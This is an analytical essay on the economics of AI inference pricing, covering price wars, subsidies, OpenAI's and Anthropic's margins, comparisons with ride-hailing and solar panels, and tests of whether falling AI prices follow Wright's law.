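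The 40-fold price cut on 21 May did not reflect a sudden 40-fold gain in chip speed. Cuts were smaller for the strongest models, and Alibaba lowered the price of Qwen-Max 3-fold, from 120 yuan to 40. Managers at Alibaba's and Baidu's cloud businesses later told the Chinese business magazine Caijing that gross margins on inference had been above 60 percent before May and were negative afterwards. The Qwen-Max cut is consistent with this. At a margin of 60 percent, a price of 120 yuan implies a cost of 48, so selling at 40 gives a margin of minus 20 percent.

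The first move in the price war did have a technical basis, though. V2 used only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token, and its design cut the data that a chip must store for each conversation by 93 percent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that summer that his company had priced V2 a little above cost, and that the large companies that matched its price had much higher costs and were paying the difference themselves.

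In March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of operation that partly support him. Renting the chips would have cost $87,072, and selling all the tokens at the list price of its R1 model would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek's real income was far lower, because many users paid nothing and others paid a cheaper rate, and the calculation leaves out the cost of research and staff. But the list price, which competitors found alarming, was still more than six times the cost of the chips.

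Prices later moved in both directions. DeepSeek launched V3 in December 2024 at a promotional price of 2 yuan per million output tokens, then raised it to 8 yuan in February 2025 and 12 in September. Later that month it cut the price to 3 yuan because a new version needed much less computation on long texts. Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by about 30 percent in February 2026, and DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash that August. The price war also reduced the number of companies training very large models. 01.AI, whose founder Kai-Fu Lee had called the price cuts a game that everyone loses, stopped training them in early 2025.

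China's Price Law has banned selling below cost to drive out competitors since 1998. In July 2025 regulators proposed amendments that would define the offence more precisely. A revised competition law that took effect in October 2025 also bars online platforms from making merchants sell below cost. The government aimed these changes mainly at industries such as solar panels, electric cars and food delivery. The rules would be hard to apply to AI because a regulator would first need to know what a token costs to produce.

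### Launch discounts and flat rates

A temporary discount can permanently distort a threshold series, because such a series never rises. If a study records V3 at its promotional price, that price stays in the series as the lowest available long after the promotion ends.

OpenAI's recent price cuts raise a similar problem. At the end of July 2026, it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent and that of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent (张 2026, *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*). Luna had been on sale for only weeks. If it had earned OpenAI's average margin from early in the year, 39 percent, and its unit cost had not changed, the cut would have taken the margin to about minus 200 percent. More likely, Luna's original margin was much higher than average, or OpenAI had found a cheaper way to run it. Roodman and Bye's comparison of o3 with Luna also ends in late July. If they used the new price, the cut accounts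 for a factor of 5 in their 725-fold fall.

With a flat-rate subscription, the price per token depends on how much the customer uses. Suppose a plan costs $20 a month and the supplier's cost is $2 per million tokens. A customer who uses 2 million tokens a month pays $10 per million, which leaves a margin of 80 percent. A customer who uses 20 million pays $1 per million, which leaves a margin of minus 100 percent. As people move from chatting to running agents, their price per token falls even though the supplier has changed nothing.

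Suppliers have found this expensive. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than he expected. Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025, after one customer on a $200 plan used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. ChatGPT's $20 plan has cost the same since February 2023. According to 张, consumer subscriptions brought in about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026. The main studies of AI prices use token prices, so these subsidies don't directly distort the rates of price decline they report. But the subsidies do lower the companies' reported margins, so those margins understate how profitable sales by the token are.

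### Do prices cover serving, training or both?

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product. For an AI developer, that cost is mostly inference. Training is counted as research and development, so a company can earn a good gross margin and still lose billions.

OpenAI did this in 2025. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives figures from the company's audited accounts. Revenue was $13.07 billion and delivering the service cost $7.5 billion, a gross margin of 43 percent. OpenAI also spent $19.18 billion on research and development and $5.73 billion on sales and marketing. For the first quarter of 2026, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙) gives revenue of $5.7 billion and a cost of revenue, mainly inference, of $3.5 billion.

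Anthropic filed its accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of that went on serving customers. That is under $3 billion against revenue of $16.3 billion, a margin of at least 82 percent. Analysts at SemiAnalysis put the margin on inference at 85 percent, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. They put the margin after all computing, which is easily confused with the inference margin, at 41 percent.

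The last column of the table divides all operating costs, including training, by revenue.

| Company and period | Revenue | Margin after serving costs | Operating costs per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7bn | 28% | $3.37 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | 43% | $2.60 |
| OpenAI, first quarter 2026 | $5.7bn | 39% | $2.63 |
| OpenAI, second quarter 2026 | $6.7bn | not known | $2.84 |
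| Anthropic, first half 2026 | $16.3bn | over 82% (estimate) | $1.04 |
| Anthropic, third quarter 2026 | $17.0bn | not known | $1.03 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both earn enough revenue to cover the cost of serving their models. Anthropic's revenue nearly covers training as well, but OpenAI's falls far short. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third.

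The cost of serving is the right measure of whether the technology has improved, because training adds nothing to the resources needed for one more answer. An investor has to count the cost of training too, because a developer that stops training will soon be selling an outdated model at a lower price.

OpenAI's losses hold its prices down. To cover all its costs in 2025, it would have had to charge 2.6 times as much and keep every customer. A price that falls 13-fold a year falls by that factor of 2.6 in four and a half months, and one that falls 3.4-fold a year does so in about nine.

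A subsidy speeds up a price decline only while the subsidy is growing, and OpenAI's did not grow relative to revenue. Its operating loss rose from $8.78 billion in 2024 to $12.3 billion in a single quarter of 2026, but its costs per dollar of revenue were lower in that quarter than in 2024. Its gross margin rose from 28 percent in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025. The identity then implies that unit costs fell by a factor about 1.25 times larger than prices did, so OpenAI's prices understated its progress over that year. This estimate is rough because the margin averages over free users, subscribers and businesses, and the mix of products changed.

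The trend since then is less clear. 龙 describes the 39 percent margin of early 2026 as an improvement on 33 percent a year earlier, while 张 describes it as a decline from the 2025 average. Both comparisons are correct, and they imply that the margin was above 39 percent in late 2025 and then fell. Prices may therefore have fallen faster than costs in early 2026.

### Why Anthropic's margin moved

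Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the ratio was still below 70 cents at the end of 2025, so most of the increase came in the first two quarters of 2026. The ratio then fell to $1.72 in the third quarter. Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, warns that the ratio does not establish a gross margin, because the computing spending includes training.

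Technology explains only part of these swings. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) compare Anthropic to an airline that leases its planes in advance and must pay for them whether or not the seats fill. Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead. In the second quarter, its revenue grew 144 percent while its computing costs grew 64 percent. Fuller use of capacity it had already bought probably explains some of the difference.

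Anthropic's computing costs rose 77 percent in the third quarter, while its revenue rose 47 percent. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company attributed the quarter's loss mainly to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations and to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term contracts. The short-notice computing made up about half of its computing bill. Rising chip prices had raised its costs, and its models had not become less efficient.

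Price competition mattered much less. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Without them, revenue would have been roughly 3 percent higher.

These margins don't show how much Anthropic pays cloud marketplaces or whether shareholders subsidize computing. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are also investors in the company. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each of them. OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of all its operating costs. If a shareholder sells computing below the market rate, the subsidy lowers the unit cost, and the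 gross margin won't reveal it.

### Ride-hailing, where only the price fell

Uber had operating losses of about $29 billion from 2016 to 2022, which its investors covered. A cheap ride took as much driver time and fuel as an expensive one. Once money became harder to raise, fares went up. Rakuten Intelligence, which analysed customers' receipts, found that the average American ride-hailing fare rose 92 percent between January 2018 and July 2021. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023.

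People often exaggerate the size of Uber's subsidy. In 2016 the transport analyst Hubert Horan calculated that passengers were paying only 41 percent of what their trips cost, but he compared Uber's losses with the part of the fare it kept instead of the whole fare. A pandemic shortage of drivers also caused some of the later 92 percent increase in fares. Even if the whole increase came from ending subsidies, years of enormous losses had cut fares by a little under half.

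OpenAI's revenue in 2025 covered 38 percent of its operating costs, similar to Horan's figure for Uber. But most of an Uber fare pays for the driver and the car, which every extra ride needs, whereas OpenAI's revenue covered the equivalent costs with 43 percent left over. Its losses came from research, marketing and overheads.

### Solar panels, where both fell

Chinese solar manufacturers received subsidies and sold below cost in some years, but their panels also became much cheaper to make. In 2012 the US Commerce Department found that two of the largest manufacturers, Trina and Suntech, were selling cells in America for less than fair value, by margins of 18 and 32 percent. It put their government subsidies at about 15 percent. Suntech's main Chinese subsidiary went bankrupt in March 2013.

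Solar panel makers sold below cost again after 2022, when Chinese companies built far more factories than the world needed. LONGi, one of the largest manufacturers, lost 8.6 billion yuan in 2024. That October, the Chinese industry association published a minimum production cost of 0.68 yuan (about 10 cents) per watt to discourage companies from bidding below it. At that cost, a company that bid 0.62 yuan would have lost about 10 percent of the sale price.

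These distortions were real, but small compared with a 279-fold fall in price. If margins had gone from 30 percent in 1976 to minus 20 percent in 2019, that change would explain a factor of 1.7, and unit cost would still have fallen 163-fold. The average decline would have been 11 percent a year (1.13-fold) instead of 12. Over two or three years, the same change in margins could easily affect prices more than technological progress does.

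Cheap loans, land and electricity are harder to correct for, because they lower the manufacturer's own costs. An accountant would record a lower unit cost even though the panel took just as much silicon and power to make. Laboratory tests of cell efficiency avoid this problem.

### High margins, then a shakeout

The Boston Consulting Group, which gave the experience curve its name, described how prices depart from it. A new product may sell below cost at first to attract buyers. As output grows, costs fall, but the leading producer holds its price up, so its margin widens and attracts competitors. When one of them cuts its price to win customers, the others have to follow, and prices fall faster than costs until the weakest companies leave the market. After this shakeout, price and cost fall together.

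Here is an invented example.

| Stage | Unit cost | Price | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early sales | $8.00 | $10.00 | 20% |
| End of the high-margin years | $2.00 | $6.00 | 67% |
| After the shakeout | $1.50 | $1.70 | 12% |

In the high-margin years, cost falls 4-fold and the price only 1.7-fold, so the price greatly understates progress. It then overstates progress during the shakeout, falling 3.5-fold while cost falls only 1.3-fold. The errors nearly cancel only when both stages are measured together, with cost falling 5.3-fold and the price 5.9-fold.

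AI seems to go through this cycle at each new level of performance, since Roodman found that prices fall fastest soon after models first reach that level. China's price war was a shakeout across a whole market.

The theory also implies that prices could fall sharply in the next few years without any improvement in the technology. If Anthropic's margin on inference is 85 percent, competition could push it down to 20 percent, and prices would then fall 5.3-fold (81 percent). Anyone who measured progress by price would mistake that drop for rapid technological progress.

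### Has any other technology had investors this generous?

A sceptic can object that precedents from solar panels and batteries don't apply to AI, because no company lost $12 billion a quarter selling them. Zitron, who doubts that OpenAI can become sustainable, sees losses "mounting year-over-year at a dramatic rate". On this view, the price of AI depends on how much investors will subsidise it, and it will rise when they lose patience, as Uber's fares did.

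Bandwidth is a counterexample. Telecom investors lost far more, yet transit prices stayed low because the cables kept carrying traffic under new owners. A trained model is similar. If OpenAI ran out of money, whoever acquired its models could keep selling access at a price that covered only the cost of the chips. Open-weight models don't need a buyer, because any host can already run them.

Subsidies cast more doubt on whether prices will keep falling as fast than on whether the past decline was real. Almost all the quality-adjusted fall in price came from new models, and investors are paying for much of the research that produces them. If they stopped, existing models would not have to become more expensive, and better chips and serving software would still lower costs, but prices would fall more slowly. Solar power relied less on investors' funding, because manufacturers paid for some of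 the research out of sales and governments paid for much of the rest.

### How to check a price cut

The easiest way to check whether subsidies or price wars are distorting a price is to compare rival hosts. If an open-weight model scores about as well as a closed one, and several unrelated hosts sell it at a similar price for a year or more, that price probably covers the cost of running it. The median price is a better guide than the lowest, which may be a promotion. Some hosts have investors who subsidise them, but a dozen companies are unlikely to lose the same amount on every token for years.

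In the identity, a rising reported margin means that cost has fallen by more than price, and a falling margin means that it has fallen by less, provided the accounting has stayed the same. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service, but it is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip designer Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accountants treat such leases more like an investment, so Anthropic's margins may change even if the cost of an answer doesn't. They want AI companies to publish the number of tokens they process and the cost per token, just as oil companies must report the average cost of producing a barrel.

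To check whether a launch price was a promotion, an analyst can look at the price again after six months and recalculate the annual rate of price decline using the later figure. An increase doesn't prove that the launch price was subsidized, because a chip shortage can also raise prices. But a low price that lasts through a shortage is strong evidence of a low cost.

Physical efficiency is the hardest check to pass by cutting margins. Useful measures include the tokens or completed tasks a system produces per chip-hour or kilowatt-hour, at the same quality and speed. Revenue per megawatt is a poor substitute. 许 reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's inference revenue rose from about $16 million to over $60 million per megawatt in a year, but a company could achieve that by charging more for the same number of tokens.

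## Do falling AI prices follow Wright's law?

No published study appears to have fitted AI prices to cumulative output. Roodman and Bye report an annual fall of 13-fold (92 percent) and Zhu reports one of 1.7-fold (40 percent), but both measure price against time. Some writers still call the decline an example of Wright's law. Metavert's *Moore's Law vs Wright's Law* describes AI inference as "perhaps the steepest Wright's Law curve in history", citing a fall in the price of GPT-4-level output from $60 per million tokens in March 2023 to under $0.40 by early 2025. Calculating a learning rate from those two prices would also require cumulative output at both dates. Rough calculations from published token counts give learning rates anywhere from 10 to 69 percent.

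### Why a straight line proves little

In 1979 the technology researcher Devendra Sahal showed why experience curves are so easy to find. Suppose cumulative output grows as x = e^(gt) and cost falls as C = e^(−mt), for completely unrelated reasons. The first equation gives t = ln x / g, and putting that into the second gives

C = x^(−m/g)

If cost falls exponentially at rate m while cumulative output grows exponentially at rate g, cost follows Wright's law with b equal to m/g. A straight line fitted on logarithmic axes will then give a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−m/g), even if output had no effect on cost. Only a change in how fast output grows, like the one in American weapons production during the Second World War, can show whether cost falls because of output or simply over time.

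A second difficulty is that the same figures can be read as output driving price or as price driving use. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, paid use rose 44-fold and the average price per token fell 83 percent between early January and mid-November 2026. These figures imply a learning rate of about 28 percent if output drives price, or a price elasticity of about 2.1 if price drives use. The relation was also unstable, as the platform's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth.

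### How much output would Wright's law need?

If the price falls by a factor of f each year and the exponent is b, cumulative output must grow each year by a factor of

f^(1/b)

If AI had the 20 percent learning rate often quoted for solar panels, b would be 0.32, and output would have to grow about 2,900-fold a year to produce a 13-fold annual fall in price. Output would have to grow about 45-fold a year to produce the 3.4-fold fall (71 percent) in the usage-weighted index of Zhang and colleagues, and only about 5-fold to produce Zhu's fall of 0.51 a year in log price.

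Google has published some of the best figures on actual growth. Pichai's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives monthly totals for all of Google's services over two years. Figures for Google's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, come from Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). OpenAI (2025) put its own API traffic at 6 billion tokens a minute, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* reports that this was 20 times the level two years earlier. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) gives weekly totals for its marketplace.

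| Tokens processed | First figure | Last figure | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all services, per month | 9.7 trillion (May 2024) | 480 trillion (May 2025) | 49-fold |
| Google, all services, per month | 480 trillion (May 2025) | 3.2 quadrillion (May 2026) | 6.7-fold |
| Google API, per minute | 7 billion (third quarter 2025) | 32 billion (third quarter 2026) | 4.6-fold |
| OpenAI API, per minute | 0.3 billion (2023) | 6 billion (October 2025) | 4.5-fold |
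| OpenRouter, per week | 5.4 trillion (December 2025) | 250 trillion (November 2026) | 46-fold |

Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that industry-wide volume was 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter in spring 2026 and growing about 10-fold a year.

These figures are rates of production, whereas Wright's law uses the total ever produced. The two grow at the same pace only if production has grown at a constant percentage rate, and Google's has not. If its monthly volume rose exponentially between each published figure and the next, its services had processed a total of about 1.5 quadrillion tokens by May 2025 and 19 quadrillion by May 2026. Its cumulative output therefore grew about 13-fold in that year, while its monthly output grew less than 7-fold.

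For OpenRouter, the correction goes in the opposite direction. It processed about 3.1 quadrillion tokens in the latest year. Its total for the year before must have been less than 250 trillion, since every full week since late September 2026 has exceeded that total. It was probably at least 100 trillion, since *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) puts OpenRouter's volume above that annual rate by mid-2025. Its cumulative output therefore grew roughly 13- to 30-fold.

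### The learning rates these figures imply

The table assumes that cumulative output grows 4.6-, 10- or 30-fold a year, which covers the range from the two large APIs to the top estimate for OpenRouter. For each price series and growth rate, it gives the learning rate at which Wright's law would fit both.

| Annual fall in price | Output grows 4.6-fold | Output grows 10-fold | Output grows 30-fold |
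|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, 1.7-fold (40%) | 21% | 14% | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 3.4-fold (71%) | 43% | 31% | 22% |
| Roodman and Bye, 13-fold (92%) | 69% | 54% | 41% |

Published learning rates for solar panels range from 10 to 47 percent. The rates in the first two rows are comparable, but most of those in the third row are not. However, the result depends more on the choice of price series than on the choice of token series, and neither has an obvious best option.

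The token counts are also poor measures of output. Epoch AI thinks Google's total very likely includes input as well as output tokens. A token from a small model that writes search summaries counts as much as one from a frontier model, and no company says how large its average model is. Token counts for the same marketplace may also use different definitions. In early December 2025, Aubakirova and Midha wrote that OpenRouter had processed more than a trillion tokens on every day of the previous week, or over 7 trillion in all. OpenRouter's later report gives 5.4 trillion for the week of 1 December.

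Agents make the problem worse. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 19 percent in December 2025 to 79 percent in November 2026. Combined with the weekly totals, those shares imply that agents' token use grew about 190-fold and all other use about 12-fold. Much of the increase in agents' tokens was cached text, which was cheap to produce.

Learning rates above 50 percent are especially suspect because they imply that customers' total spending falls as output grows. If output grows 10-fold and its price falls 13-fold, spending drops 23 percent. Yet OpenAI's revenue grew about 3.5-fold in 2025. The figures conflict because the 13-fold price drop is for a fixed level of performance, while the 10-fold growth counts tokens from models of every level, and customers kept moving to better ones.

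One remedy is to measure output at constant quality by dividing revenue by the quality-adjusted price. If revenue grows by a factor of r, output in these units grows by r · f, and the exponent becomes

b = ln f / (ln f + ln r)

With r at 3.5, the learning rates are 18 percent for Zhu's series, 29 percent for Zhang and colleagues' series and 37 percent for the 13-fold fall. The exponent stays below 1, and the learning rate below 50 percent, as long as revenue is growing. Measuring output this way makes the units consistent, but any fall in price now automatically raises measured output, so the calculation would produce a learning rate even for a product whose makers learned nothing.

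### Is there any change of pace to exploit?

Google's API traffic has grown the most steadily of the series. It rose from 7 billion tokens a minute to just over 10 billion in the next quarter, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. It reached about 22 billion in the second quarter of 2026, as Pichai reported, and nearly 32 billion in the third. Constant growth of 46 percent a quarter would have given 10.2, 21.8 and 31.8 billion for those quarters. When growth is this regular, Wright's law and a time trend predict the same prices.

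Other series did change pace, but in opposite directions. Google's total grew 49-fold in one year and under 7-fold in the next, while OpenRouter's growth sped up from roughly tenfold a year to 46-fold. Wright's law would predict that prices fall more slowly based on Google's series and faster based on OpenRouter's. Zhu's index fell steeply in 2025 and hardly moved in the first seven months of 2026, which fits Google's slowdown, but most of that pattern comes from a handful of new models.

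A shortage of chips could provide a better test. Suppose it slows the growth of cumulative output from 10-fold a year to 3.4-fold, Epoch AI's estimate for the growth of inference capacity. If Wright's law explains the current 3.4-fold annual fall in price (71 percent), prices should then fall only about 1.9-fold a year (48 percent). If prices instead follow a time trend, they would keep falling 3.4-fold a year. The test would need data on unit costs rather than prices, because sellers can raise their margins during a shortage. Suppliers might also get around the limit by moving customers to smaller models.

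### What would count as experience?

Tokens served are a less natural measure of experience than aircraft built, because workers learn to build faster with practice, while a model's parameters don't change when it answers a request. Serving more tokens could still lower costs indirectly. Engineers find bottlenecks when a system is busy, developers can train later models on records of use, and revenue pays for research. For example, Pichai says that heavy use of Google's own developer tools, which processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than 3 trillion by May, helped Google improve its Gemini 3.5 models. But those tokens went into developing a product, so they were closer to research than to production.

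Output could also be measured in chips, since chipmakers make similar objects in huge numbers. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If output is measured by that computing power, the price series of Zhang and colleagues implies a learning rate of 61 percent, compared with 31 percent if it is measured in industry-wide tokens. Part of the growth in computing power comes from better chips, so the number of chips is growing more slowly and would imply an even higher rate. People also don't learn to design more efficient models by making chips, and such models account for most of the fall in price.

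Developers' experience of training models may be the more relevant kind of experience. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing used to train frontier language models is growing 5-fold a year, which implies a learning rate of 41 percent for the same price series. Novikov compares training to Wright's law. A model's errors fall as a power of the data, parameters and computing that go into it, so an engineer who plans a training run uses a similar curve, "with tokens in place of aircraft". The resemblance is only mathematical, because these curves, called scaling laws, describe how much better a model gets as its developer spends more on training, not how much cheaper answers get as suppliers produce more of them.

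A forecast also depends on whose experience is counted. Atouife and Jenkins studied this for machines that split water to make hydrogen. The two main types use different materials and factories, so experience with one may not make the other cheaper. The same may be true of Chinese and Western producers of one type. Atouife and Jenkins found that a forecast can change greatly depending on whether the four combinations of type and region share one learning curve or each have their own.

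AI probably lies between these extremes. Knowledge spreads quickly through published methods, open-weight models and engineers who change jobs, but developers keep their training recipes and serving software private. The industry-wide 10-fold growth is the right measure of experience if every company learns from every other, but OpenAI's own traffic is better if it learns mostly from its own work.

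### Adding research spending

Energy economists developed two-factor curves because an ordinary experience curve gives output the credit for everything that research achieved in the meantime. A two-factor curve has a separate term for each:

C = C₀ · X^(−b) · R^(−c)

X is cumulative output and R is the stock of knowledge, which researchers usually estimate by adding up past research spending and subtracting an amount each year for knowledge that has become outdated. Doubling X lowers cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), an effect called learning by doing, and doubling R lowers it by 1 − 2^(−c), an effect called learning by searching.

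AI developers spend so much on research that this is the more realistic model, but it is even harder to estimate. If X grows at a rate g and R at a rate h, the annual fall in log cost is

m = b · g + c · h

This is one equation with two unknowns, so it has no unique solution. The three combinations below fit the 3.4-fold annual fall in price equally well if output grows 10-fold a year and research grows as fast as frontier training computing, which grows 5-fold a year.

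| Learning by doing, per doubling of output | Learning by searching, per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| 31% | 0% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 0% | 41% |

A change in one growth rate would help to choose between these explanations only if the other rate did not change similarly. If the first row is right, cutting research budgets would not slow the fall in prices as long as people kept using AI, whereas if the last row is right, prices would stop falling without more research, however many tokens people used.

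Hosts of open-weight models offer a possible way to separate the effect of better serving from that of research on new models, since many of them serve models without developing any. An analyst could track one host's unit cost for an unchanged model on the same chips as its traffic grows. Any fall in that cost would come from better serving. This would require hosts to disclose costs they now keep private.

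### New models instead of more of the same

Wright's law in its original form predicts the unit cost of a single product. If a developer serves a new model at a steady rate, the model will have produced 12 times as many tokens after twelve months as after one, or about 3.6 doublings. At a learning rate of 20 percent, unit cost should fall 55 percent over those eleven months.

Posted prices do not show this. Zhu's matched-model index of existing models fell 7 percent a year (1.07-fold). Over 3.6 doublings, that would be a learning rate of about 2 percent. Developers may be keeping prices fixed while their costs fall, so the index is stronger evidence about prices than about learning. But it rules out the simplest version of the claim, that each AI model gets cheaper for customers as its developer serves more of it.

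The experience curve for solar panels also covers many designs, so the contrast with AI is smaller than it first seems. But a new panel design usually improved only modestly on an old one and came from the same manufacturing industry. A new AI model can replace a much more expensive one within months and make much of the older model's design irrelevant.

Roodman and Bye find that prices fall more slowly as a performance level ages, which could support Wright's law. The annual fall in price slows from 75-fold (99 percent) at first to 4.7-fold (79 percent) two years later. Wright's law predicts a slowdown of this general shape, because hardly anyone has produced tokens of that quality when models first reach a level, so cumulative output can double many times in a few months, while later doublings take longer.

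The numbers are less favourable to Wright's law. At a 20 percent learning rate, output at that performance level would have to grow more than 600,000-fold a year at first and still 120-fold a year two years later. At a 50 percent learning rate, it would have to grow 75-fold and then 4.7-fold, which is believable. So Wright's law can describe the slowdown if learning is far faster than it was for solar panels. Shrinking margins can also describe it. Without token counts for each level of performance, we cannot tell how much learning and shrinking margins each contribute.

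### Forecasting from three years of data

A forecaster can extend a time trend without knowing why prices fall. Farmer and Lafond worked out how far such forecasts are likely to miss. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of cost changes each period by a fixed trend plus a random shock, and later periods don't undo the shock. The standard deviation of the forecast error, in logs, is then

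K · √(τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the standard deviation of the shocks, τ is the number of periods ahead and m is the number of past periods used to estimate the trend. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it grows faster because the same error is repeated in every period. The two terms are equal when τ equals m. Farmer and Lafond tested the theory by forecasting known costs from earlier data. Once they allowed for each technology's volatility, the forecast errors had similar distributions for very different products.

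About three years of quarterly AI data give an m of 12, with prices falling by an average of 47 percent a quarter. This example assumes a volatility, K, of 0.4, which means that prices might fall by anywhere from 21 to 64 percent in a typical quarter. The last column shows the results for a hypothetical 40-year record with the same volatility.

| Years ahead | Total fall if the trend continues | Typical error, 3-year record | Typical error, 40-year record |
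|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 3 | 2,000-fold | 7-fold | 4-fold |
| 5 | 330,000-fold | 19-fold | 7-fold |

A typical error of 7-fold means that about two thirds of outcomes should lie within a factor of 7 of the forecast. For a forecast three years ahead, that range is a total price fall of about 290-fold to 14,000-fold.

Collecting prices more often would not help much, because only a longer record reduces the error in the trend. With monthly instead of quarterly data, m and τ are both three times as large, but each month's shock has a third of the variance of a quarter's, so the expected error is the same.

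These ranges are probably too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in neighbouring years tend to be related, which widens the errors. The formula also assumes a constant trend, which is doubtful for AI. Using the 13-fold average, we would forecast that the price of today's best performance will fall about 2,200-fold in three years. Using the 4.7-fold rate for older levels, we would forecast a fall of about 100-fold. These forecasts differ by a factor of 21, three times the typical error that the formula gives for that horizon.
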